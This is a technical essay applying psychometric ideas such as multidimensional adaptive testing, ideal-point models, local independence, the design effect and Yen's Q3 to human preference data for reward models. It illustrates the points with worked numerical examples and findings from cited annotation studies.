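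| Correlation in training | Pairs on which the attributes disagree | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem. The actual correlation between the attributes in UltraFeedback is 0.63, so under the formula's assumptions they disagree on about 28 per cent of pairs.

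Adaptive selection suits this problem. When pairs are chosen at random and the odds are near even, the information about how people trade one attribute against the other is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the attributes. At a correlation of 0.9, we would need ten times as many random pairs as at zero to get the same information. D-optimal selection favours the few informative pairs, because the variance of the predicted score gap is largest where the attributes conflict. But if a reward model has merged the two attributes into one feature, it can't be used to identify those pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data in which researchers deliberately control the attributes.

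Separate scales don't help if each kind of person judges only one kind of prompt. In another experiment, each simulated annotator judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each group saw only the prompts written for its own goal, all three models, including two with a separate output for each goal, were less than 55 per cent accurate on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved when the groups' prompts overlapped more.

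### Adaptive tests with several traits

Since the 1980s, psychometricians have developed adaptive tests that measure several traits at once. Mulder and van der Linden point out that the best rule for selecting questions depends on whether the test-maker wants to measure all the traits, only some of them, or a weighted total.

Each simulated test measured two traits using items from a bank of 200. It began with five fixed items, and then a rule chose 30 more. The table shows the average squared error of the estimates. Dₛ-optimality is a version of D-optimality that selects items for precision only on chosen traits, here the first, and treats the other as a nuisance parameter.

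| Rule | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.911 | 0.868 |
| D-optimality | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| A-optimality | 0.439 | 0.429 |
| E-optimality | 1.273 | 0.892 |
| Dₛ-optimality, first trait only | 0.383 | 0.525 |

Compared with D-optimality, focusing on the first trait reduced the error for that trait by 11 per cent and increased the error for the second by 16 per cent. E-optimality did worse than choosing items at random, and Mulder and van der Linden advise against using it in adaptive tests.

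An item-selection rule sometimes has to include questions about a trait it treats as a nuisance. Suppose a developer wants to know how much people value accuracy, but in most earlier pairs the more accurate response was also longer. Suppose also that the precision matrix for the accuracy and length weights is [5, 2; 2, 1], so the variance of the accuracy weight is 1/(5 × 1 − 2 × 2) = 1. A new pair that differs by 2 points on accuracy alone, with both responses equally likely to be chosen, would reduce this variance to 0.50. The same difference on length alone, with the same odds, would reduce it to 0.33, because the answer would help determine how much of the earlier preference came from length.

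If a developer wants a single total, Mulder and van der Linden recommend choosing the weights as an explicit policy and minimising the variance of the weighted total, rather than fitting one trait to data that need several. For a shared reward model, the developer would openly decide how much warmth should count against brevity, instead of letting it depend on the mix of annotators and pairs.

### Forced choice in personality tests

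Multidimensional forced-choice personality tests face almost the same problem as preference data. People see a block of statements about different traits and rank them by how well they apply. Frick (2023), in *Estimating and Using Block Information in the Thurstonian IRT Model*, explains that this format reduces faking and avoids biases in how people use rating scales. But the answers are relative, which makes the tests harder to build.

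Suppose someone has to choose between "I make friends easily", which measures extraversion, and "I keep my desk tidy", which measures conscientiousness. If both statements have the same discrimination, the choice depends only on the difference between the two traits, so a person who is high on both chooses like a person who is low on both. Replacing the second statement with "I leave my things lying around" makes the choice depend on the sum of the traits. A test with both kinds of pair can estimate each trait.

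Pairs of AI responses work the same way. A choice between a short, cool response and a long, warm one depends on the user's weight on brevity minus their weight on warmth, while a choice between a short, warm response and a long, cool one depends on the sum of the two weights. An item bank needs pairs of both kinds, or pairs that vary one attribute at a time.

Frick also cites evidence that a statement's parameters change with the statements around it, and therefore recommends treating each block of statements as a fixed unit. Reward models instead treat responses as independent when they score each one separately and subtract the scores. If a 200-word answer seems long beside a 50-word one but short beside an essay, the developer may need to calibrate each pair as a unit.

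### Preferred lengths and other ideal points

Monotonicity requires that the chance of a positive answer never falls as the trait rises. This fails for many tastes when people judge responses one at a time. For example, if the trait is a user's preferred response length, a 200-word response suits someone who wants 200 words better than someone who wants 100 or 400. The chance of approval therefore first rises with the trait and then falls.

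Psychologists call the preferred value an ideal point. Models based on ideal points are called unfolding models, a name that comes from Clyde Coombs's work in the 1950s. If we fold the scale at a person's ideal point, the options' distances from the fold give that person's ranking. Frick describes adaptive personality tests that use an unfolding model.

A model with a linear weight for length can make a user who has an ideal length look indifferent to length. For example, if a user values a response of L hundred words at −(L − θ)² and has an ideal point θ of 2, the user prefers 200 words to 100 and 200 to 300, each with probability 0.73. The longer response wins 73 per cent of the first comparisons and 27 per cent of the second, so a linear model trained equally on both gives length a weight of zero. This is the same error as in the divided population, but here it arises from one person with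 a definite preference. If the data contained only the first comparison, the model would instead predict that the user prefers 800 words to 700.

With the quadratic formula, comparisons have a convenient property. Let s and l be the lengths of the shorter and longer responses. The log-odds that the user prefers the longer one are

(s − θ)² − (l − θ)² = 2(l − s)(θ − (s + l)/2)

The θ² terms cancel, leaving the two-parameter model. The difficulty is the midpoint between the two lengths, and the discrimination is twice the difference between them. The chance of choosing the longer response therefore always rises with the user's preferred length, even though approval of a single response doesn't always rise with it.

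An ordinary adaptive test can therefore look for the ideal point. If the current estimate is 200 words, a choice between 100 and 300 words gives 4 units of information, and a choice between 150 and 250 gives 1. A taste model can also represent this kind of preference if the developer adds squared length to its features.

The monotonicity of comparisons depends on the quadratic formula. Someone who wants a 2,000-word essay might find 100 and 200 words equally useless, but the formula predicts a very strong preference for 200. If preferences weaken like this when both responses are far from the ideal point, the chance of choosing the longer response rises towards certainty and then falls back to one half as the ideal point increases. Comparisons then violate monotonicity too.

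The ideal point can also depend on the task. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A single preferred length per user would be wrong for both tasks, unless the model measures length relative to what the task usually requires.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with PAL, a method that represents each user as an ideal point. After 20 answers from simulated users, PReF's responses beat the starting model's 85 per cent of the time, and PAL's did so 61 per cent of the time. These users came from the Attributes dataset, where each one favours an extreme, such as concise or verbose responses. The result therefore provides little evidence about people who want a moderate length.

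### When one scale is enough

A single scale works well if people agree on which direction is better, as with correct dates or code that runs. It can also be the better choice when people differ only slightly. Suppose the weights users place on warmth have a standard deviation of 0.3 around a known average, and each answer adds 0.2 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) of a user's estimated weight. Ten questions would reduce the standard deviation of that estimate only from 0.30 to 0.28. Using the average for everyone would be almost as accurate and require no questions.

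The small gains on sushi, jokes and films suggest that one scale is often nearly enough. So do the results on the original PRISM data, where most personalised methods did no better than a shared model. But average accuracy can hide serious failures on a minority of pairs. If adding a second trait raised accuracy from 50 to 88 per cent on one pair in twenty and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would rise by less than two points. A developer should also check accuracy separately for pairs that differ mainly in length, tone or another likely source of disagreement.

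Some products have to give everyone the same response, so they need a single score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the best such score is the average reward across user types. Calculating this average requires information about the annotators, so even a developer who wants only one scale should record who gave each answer.

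## Local independence and answers that overlap

A record of who gave each answer also helps a developer judge how much evidence the answers contain. Twenty answers from one annotator in one sitting usually provide less information than twenty answers from twenty people, because a mood or a temporary standard can affect all of the one annotator's answers. The standard formulas for reward models and adaptive tests count both sets the same. They assume local independence, which means that once we know a person's latent traits, one answer provides no information about another.

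If x₁ to xₙ are a person's answers and θ is their trait, or list of traits, then

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

Under local independence, the probability of a set of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer. The logarithm of that product is a sum, so an adaptive test can add up the information from separate items to get its standard error. If the answers aren't locally independent, the product is wrong, and so are the standard error and any stopping point based on it.

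### Independence once the trait is fixed

Suppose half of all users like short responses and pick them 80 per cent of the time, and the other half pick them 20 per cent of the time. Each user judges two pairs, and the answers are locally independent, meaning that they are independent within each group. Across the whole population, the short response wins 50 per cent of the votes on each pair, so if the answers were independent there too, 25 per cent of users would pick it both times. But 34 per cent do, because 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, so the answers are dependent in the population.

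If a developer leaves the taste for brevity out of the model, the two answers have an unexplained correlation of (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.36. A missing trait therefore violates local independence, so this assumption is closely tied to unidimensionality. If a one-trait model leaves no correlation between the answers, it needs no second trait.

Some dependence arises instead because one answer determines another. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, give the example of a health questionnaire with several questions about walking. Anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one mile. The paper distinguishes this response dependence from a missing trait, although both leave extra correlations between answers. Rankings create response dependence too, because an annotator who ranks response A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Analysts can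 sometimes represent response dependence as an extra trait, such as a personal liking for response A that affects every pair containing it.

Local independence doesn't require answers to be identically distributed. One pair can be a near-tie and another one-sided, and the joint probability of the answers can still be the product of their individual probabilities. Answers can also be identically distributed but dependent. If an annotator tosses a coin once to decide whether to choose the first or second response in every pair, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being the first response, but any one answer determines all the others.

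The independence of irrelevant alternatives is also a separate assumption. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same when we add a third. Suppose people choose a poem and an essay equally often, and we add a second essay that is almost identical to the first. If the two essays split the essay vote, the shares become 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and the odds of the poem against the first essay rise from 1 to 2. This violates the assumption even if each person answers only once and nobody influences anyone else.

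### What twenty answers are worth

Suppose n answers from one session each have variance s², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ that the trait doesn't explain.

1. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)ρs².
2. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ is the design effect, which survey statisticians use for people sampled in groups. With 20 answers and a residual correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 20 answers carry about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.7. The next table shows how many independent answers would give the same information as a session.

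| Answers in the session | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 |

A session of any length is worth at most 1/ρ independent answers, which is 10 when ρ is 0.1. A developer who wants 100 answers would do better to collect five in each of 20 sessions than 20 in each of five, because the first design is worth about 71 independent answers and the second about 34.

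An adaptive test that ignores this overlap stops too early. Suppose each answer adds 0.2 units of information about a user's brevity weight, and the test ends when the standard error reaches 0.5. That takes 4 units, so the test stops after 20 answers. If the answers have a residual correlation of 0.1, the real standard error is about 0.85, and a 95 per cent interval calculated from 0.5 contains the true weight only about 75 per cent of the time. More questions in the same session can't bring the real standard error below about 0.71.

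The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. They apply the same formula to annotators who share an employer and working conditions. If 1,000 people in groups of 200 each give one judgment, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments provide as much information as 48 independent ones.

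Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate correlation from bias, which matters because a wider standard error doesn't remove a bias. Suppose a fifth of judgments come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more consoling response by 15 percentage points. The overall share of judgments favoring that response rises by 3 points, however many annotators take part. On an evenly matched pair, that adds about 0.12 to the fitted score gap. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no new data.

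*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how much an AI judge's repeated ratings overlap by having language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the instructions, so asking the same model again is a poor substitute for asking another person.

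### Shared prompts and split rankings

Comparisons can overlap when they use the same prompt. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) tested whether this affects standard errors, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. Allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated barely changed the standard errors, with a median ratio of 1.000, but prompts rarely repeat on the site, so there was little overlap to find. The test didn't group votes by voter, so it can't show that one person's votes are independent.

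Lee also calculated how a very small correlation between judgments could affect the number needed. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting that one model wins 55 per cent of the time, we need 1,051 independent judgments. If every pair of judgments had a correlation of 0.0001, we would need 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number would be enough, because the judgments could never provide more information than 1,000 independent ones. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it puts all the judgments in a single group.

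The overlap is much greater when developers split rankings into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Judging each pair separately could produce about 69 billion patterns of choices, but only 362,880 of them match a ranking.

If all the responses are equally good, we can calculate the design effect exactly. The chance that A beats both B and C is 1/3, because each of the three is equally likely to rank first. If the comparisons were independent, the chance would be 1/4. The correlation between A's two results is therefore (1/3 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1/3. Each response takes part in eight comparisons, so the design effect is 1 + 7 × 1/3 = 3.3. Treating the comparisons as independent makes the standard error of a score gap too small by a factor of 1.8.

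The usual training formula treats pairs from the same ranking as independent. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the reward model's log-likelihood is a sum over pairs, so the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses count as much as 36 pairs from different annotators. According to Lambert's book, shuffling InstructGPT's pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch and averaged their losses. Each prompt then has the same weight whether the annotator ranked four responses or nine, even though the longer ranking contains more information.

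Answers can also overlap within a single pair if annotators judge it on several criteria. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that crowdworkers' answers on one criterion affected their answers on others. For example, someone who has just marked a response as accurate may also find it clearer, so the two ratings would partly reflect the same impression.

### When an earlier question changes a later answer

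The order of questions can have a sizeable effect on the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6 per cent of tweets when the hate speech question came first, and in 39.3 per cent when it came second.

Earlier items can also set the standard for later ones. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next texts seemed more objective and got lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but the mechanism is plausible. In the experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), workers had to place each item in one of ten bands by its rank among all the items and could not go back, so they had to rank the first item before seeing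 any others.

Comparisons avoid part of this problem. If a brilliant answer makes an annotator equally harsh on both responses in the next pair, the harshness cancels, as a generous mood does in Andrich's derivation. But the effect doesn't cancel if the earlier item changes what the annotator looks for. After ten rambling responses, someone may care more about brevity for the rest of the session, which will affect all their later choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also suggests that on ambiguous questions, people may form the preference only while answering.

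### Position habits and fatigue

An annotator may also habitually choose the response on the left. In the human comparisons that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined, people chose the second response almost exactly 50 per cent of the time. All three AI judges favoured the second response, one of them more than 60 per cent of the time. The human figure is an average, though, so some people could favour the first position and others the second.

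Developers usually randomise the order of the responses. This stops an annotator's position habit from favouring one response, but the habit still shrinks the estimated gap between them. Suppose the better response has a one-point lead, and an annotator's habit adds one point to whichever response appears first. The better response wins 88 per cent of the time in first position and 50 per cent in second, or 69 per cent on average. A model without a term for position would estimate a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. Adding one position parameter per annotator would correct this, if the dataset records which response came first.

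The evidence on fatigue is harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the change was clearest for two of the three students.

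The longer late runs are only weak evidence of dependence. They could mean that tired students were repeating themselves, but independent labels in the dataset's final proportions would already produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels, and a batch with more neutral tweets would produce longer ones.

Agreement was related most strongly to timing. It was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread out their work. But later batches also had longer gaps, so timing is hard to separate from fatigue. The high agreement within a minute might reflect dependence, if the students sometimes sat together and talked about the tweets.

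*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of preference labels fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators just picked a response, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they could also express hesitation. Each format had only five annotators, so differences between people could explain these results.

Fatigue can make answers depend on one another when some people tire sooner than others. Their late answers then share an error that a term for the question's place in the session doesn't capture. Such a term can account for fatigue if everyone becomes less careful at the same rate.

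People's judgments can also change between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether sentences from research papers were annoying. Each saw 80 sentences again without being told they were repeats, and they kept their original label on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator labelled 5.6 per cent of sentences from recent papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0 per cent in another, working on the two batches on different days. The rate was flat within each batch.

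If a session were equally likely to have either rate, two labels from the same session would correlate at only about 0.007, but a session of 300 labels would have a design effect of 3. Small shifts can therefore matter to developers who employ a few annotators for long sessions, even if they would hardly affect a short adaptive test.

### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the response a user picks in the first turn often becomes part of the prompt for the second. This alone does not violate local independence. An adaptive test also uses earlier answers to choose the next question, and the product formula can still hold for the questions it asks.

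The formula fails when the earlier exchange changes how the user judges later responses. Someone who has just caught the assistant in a factual error may check facts more strictly until the conversation ends. Their later choices then all give accuracy extra weight temporarily, which a model would wrongly count as repeated evidence of a lasting preference.

Bose and colleagues had a similar problem in one experiment, where the simulated user elaborated on each answer instead of replying briefly. The language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions began to refer to earlier statements that the user had never made, and the simulator responded as if they were real. The simulator's answers then depended on the conversation as well as on the user's profile.

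A simple precaution is to keep one comparison per conversation. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* kept only the first turn and one randomly chosen record for each repeated prompt. This removes both kinds of overlap, but it also removes the data on what people prefer later in a conversation.

### How CAPE multiplies its answers

CAPE, the method that asks users about criteria such as tone and humour, shows how the assumption works in practice. In the version that sorts users into types, the probability of a user's answers is a product:

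P(v₁, v₂, … | z) = P(v₁ | z) × P(v₂ | z) × …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the answers and z is the user's type. After each answer, the method multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that a user of that type would give that answer.

In the earlier example of casual and formal users, a "yes" to a conversational tone multiplied the odds that the user was casual by four, raising the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose the next question is about informal wording, separates the two types equally well, and always gets the same answer as the question about tone. After the second "yes", the correct probability is still 80 per cent, but the formula multiplies the odds by four again and gives 94 per cent. The predicted chance that the user wants humour then rises to 67 per cent instead of staying at 60.

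The rule for choosing questions has the same flaw. It assigns the question about wording an expected information gain of 0.13, when the real gain is zero. A system that can ask only five questions would waste one of them.

Calibration could reveal this overlap, since the two answers would match in every complete profile. A model with more types could represent it. The linear regression version is also less vulnerable to the overlap, because it can divide the weight between two overlapping questions instead of counting both in full.

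Neither version can learn effects that arise only during the interview. For example, a question about humour might make a user think of jokes and therefore ask for a lighter tone, but complete profiles from a fixed questionnaire don't show how that answer would change if the questions came in a different order. Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users who answered from fixed profiles, so the experiments can't show how much such effects would reduce its accuracy with people.

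### Finding dependence with Q3

A popular check for local independence is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits the model and calculates a residual for each answer, which is the answer (1 for positive, 0 for negative) minus the predicted probability of a positive answer. If that probability is 0.8, the residual is 0.2 for a positive answer and −0.8 for a negative one. Q3 is the correlation, across respondents, between the residuals of two items. A high value means the two items have something in common that the trait doesn't explain.

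Q3 is usually slightly negative even when local independence holds, because the analyst uses the same answers to estimate each person's trait and to compute their residuals, which therefore tend to balance out. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* quotes Yen's approximation for the expected value, −1/(n − 1) for n items, which is −0.11 for ten items and −0.05 for twenty.

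Researchers don't agree on how high Q3 must be to indicate local dependence. Christensen and colleagues found published cut-offs ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. They simulated 204 kinds of dataset without local dependence, 10,000 times each. The largest Q3 that arose by chance depended on the number of items, people and answer options. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model to find a suitable cut-off for each dataset.

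A simpler rule is to look for Q3 values more than 0.2 above the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* used this rule to find redundant questions. The radiography survey was judged to meet local independence with Q3 values from −0.37 to 0.26, although 0.26 would probably fail this rule.

Q3 also needs many people to answer the same two items, which rarely happens with preference data. In PReF's simulated version of PRISM, 50 users judged each of about 2,200 pairs. On average, two of those pairs had fewer than two users in common, which is far too few to estimate a correlation.

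A developer can instead combine the residuals from many pairs of answers that are related in the same way. The sign of each residual should have the same meaning, for instance positive when it favours the longer response, so that the residuals are comparable and any pattern in them suggests a cause.

| Where the residuals correlate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Comparisons that share a response | A personal liking for that response |
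| Neighbouring questions, less so distant ones | Carry-over from one question to the next |
| Any two questions in one session, but not across sessions | A temporary mood or standard |
| The same person's answers in every session | A missing trait |

### Changing the model or the questions

A testlet is a group of items that share material, such as several questions about one reading passage. Testlet models add a personal term γ for each group:

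P(positive answer) = σ(θ + γ − b)

Someone who happens to know the passage's subject has a high γ for all its questions. The model can then attribute part of their success to the passage instead of to reading ability. With comparisons, a term for the whole prompt would cancel, so the terms must belong to the responses:

log-odds = (r₁ + g₁) − (r₂ + g₂)

Here g₁ and g₂ are one annotator's personal likings for the two responses. If an annotator loves a poem because it mentions their home town, their g for the poem is high in every pair that includes it. Further comparisons by the same annotator can't separate that liking from the poem's general quality, but other annotators' choices can, so the model needs several people to judge the same responses. It doesn't account for a mood that affects an annotator's choices across unrelated prompts.

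Random effects for sessions account for a user's changing moods by letting their weights vary around a long-run average from one session to the next. If the brevity weight varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its long-run average can't fall below 0.5 after one session, however many questions the user answers. With four sessions, the limit falls to 0.25. Developers need data from users who came back for more than one session to estimate how much the weight varies.

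Clustered standard errors require less modelling. The analyst keeps the same estimates and adds the products of residuals from the same person to their variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the result as a sliding scale, from counting a group's answers as one when they always agree to counting each answer separately when they are uncorrelated. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used this method for people who each rated up to eight short descriptions.

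Clustering standard errors by respondent works well with hundreds of respondents but is unreliable with few. The Skywork project had fewer than twenty annotators, so clustering by annotator would give only a rough standard error despite the thousands of labels. Clustering does not help during an adaptive test for one user, because there is only one group.

Shuffling the questions prevents order effects from consistently favouring the same items. In the study of annoying sentences, random order spread the annotators' drift evenly across the kinds of sentence, so comparisons between kinds were more reliable than the overall rates. But each person's answers can still influence one another. In the Estonian dataset, each annotator saw the items in a different random order, which may have added to the disagreement between annotators. An adaptive test can't shuffle freely because it is designed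 to choose the order.

For rankings, developers can model the whole ranking at once. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model treats it as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain. For three responses ranked A, B, C,

P(A, B, C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

A ranking of nine then counts as eight choices instead of 36 comparisons. If the model is right, so are its standard errors. With nine equally good responses, the variance of a score gap is about 12 per cent lower than when we split the ranking into pairs. But this formula assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so near-identical responses can distort the scores. It also doesn't account for an annotator who ranks responses to many prompts by the same temporary standard.

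For a single user, the most practical remedy may be to spread the questions over several days. If the residual correlation within a session is 0.1 and sessions are otherwise independent, five questions on each of four days give as much information as about 14 independent answers, compared with 7 for all twenty in one session. This works only if the user's preferences stay the same over the four days.

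## Stable preferences and questions that mean the same to everyone

Item response theory makes two assumptions more basic than unidimensionality and local independence. The respondent must have a preference to measure, and each item must mean the same thing to everyone. If either fails, a developer can estimate the parameters precisely and still learn little about what people want.

### Asking the same question twice

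In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history. One response used personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, making 75 comparisons in all, and favoured the same response 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

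Someone with an 80 per cent chance of picking their favourite each time would also match themselves 68 per cent of the time. Some participants may have switched to "about the same", so outright reversals probably happened less than 32 per cent of the time. The sample was also very small, with only ten people.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time gives different answers on two occasions 32 per cent of the time. The hardest kidney choices were therefore about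 as unstable as the choices between AI responses.

General statements seem to last longer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them their own descriptions of how an AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although 47 per cent edited it when given the chance. However, it is easier to agree with your own earlier words than to make the same choice again without a reminder.

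The participants also talked to four AI models, then rated and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 69 per cent of the time. They gave both answers in the same sitting, so a change of preference over time can't explain the mismatch.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. Standard practice takes for granted that each annotator has a preference and that the task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues instead place answers on a spectrum:

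- A stable preference stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, and it fits the person's other views.
- People build a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change when different considerations do.
- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it, which someone gives because the form asks for one.

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also put answers that come from confusion about the task in a separate category.

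Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 cases of confusion and 1 real but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

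These cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent answers. They also relied on their own view of what people could plausibly care about to sort the cases. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that such a score might express. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

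The overall rate in PRISM is uncertain too. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of 683 pairs of near-identical items, but the average difference across all pairs was 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with 80 per cent of them differing by less than 15.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, provides clearer evidence. Three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words. The same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases, and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

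The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this difference could come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

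They propose four checks, which a developer can run on a small part of a dataset:

| Check | What the annotator judges again | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item in a later session | No preference |
| Wording | The same question in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | The same responses in swapped positions | Little effort, or a position habit |
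| Related items | Other items about the same value | No settled view |

An annotator can pass all four and still misunderstand the question. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even though the developer also meant "supportive".

### When a constructed preference is worth measuring

A defender of current practice can reply that preferences don't have to be fixed to be useful. If someone picks response A over response B in 75 per cent of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a gap of 1.10 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. Users of the finished product will also form opinions on the spot, so a measurement that predicts those opinions is useful.

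However, the measurement has to use the same mix of contexts as real use. Suppose the person picks A 90 per cent of the time when thinking about tone and 60 per cent of the time when thinking about accuracy. An annotation task that brings both to mind equally often gives 75 per cent. If the person thinks about tone in one real conversation out of five and about accuracy in the rest, the figure in real use is 66 per cent, which corresponds to a gap between A and B of 0.66 points on the log-odds scale.

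Non-attitudes do limited damage if they are random. If 40 per cent of annotators have no view and choose at random, while 80 per cent of the rest prefer option A, then A wins 68 per cent of the votes instead of 80. Its lead shrinks, but it still wins.

The distortion is worse if people without a view choose by habit. Suppose the 40 per cent without a view pick the longer response nine times out of ten, while 70 per cent of the rest prefer the shorter one. The longer response then wins 54 per cent of the votes. Adding more annotators of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

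### Stated priorities and rewarded features

If people's choices are unstable, developers could ask them directly what they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well what people say they value matches the scores they give AI responses. They used data from PRISM, whose participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as creativity and safety, and then scored responses from 21 AI models. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

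The researchers measured twelve features of each response's text. They designed seven to match the attributes in the survey. For example, they used varied vocabulary as a measure of creativity. The other five, including length and refusal language, had no counterpart in the survey. The researchers then compared responses to the same prompt.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the other features held constant. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and refusal language subtracted 2.1, while phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

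People's stated priorities hardly predicted which text features they rewarded. When someone rated an attribute one standard deviation more important relative to their other priorities, the effect of the matching feature rose by an average of 0.09 points (standard error 0.08). The average increase was 0.93 points when the researchers replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. People who said they valued creativity gave higher scores to models that others found creative, but not to responses with more varied vocabulary.

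Most of the text features were poor measures of the attributes as people perceived them, so the study doesn't show that people are wrong about what they value. Longer responses, for instance, seemed more factual to participants, so someone who cares about facts may reward length without caring about it directly.

Specific requests were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings. This favours asking users about concrete properties, although the rules for detecting such requests found only about a fifth of them.

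Information about the person barely improved predictions. A single model for everyone ordered 65.8 per cent of held-out response pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised that figure by 0.13 percentage points, whereas using a better shared model raised it by 1.11.

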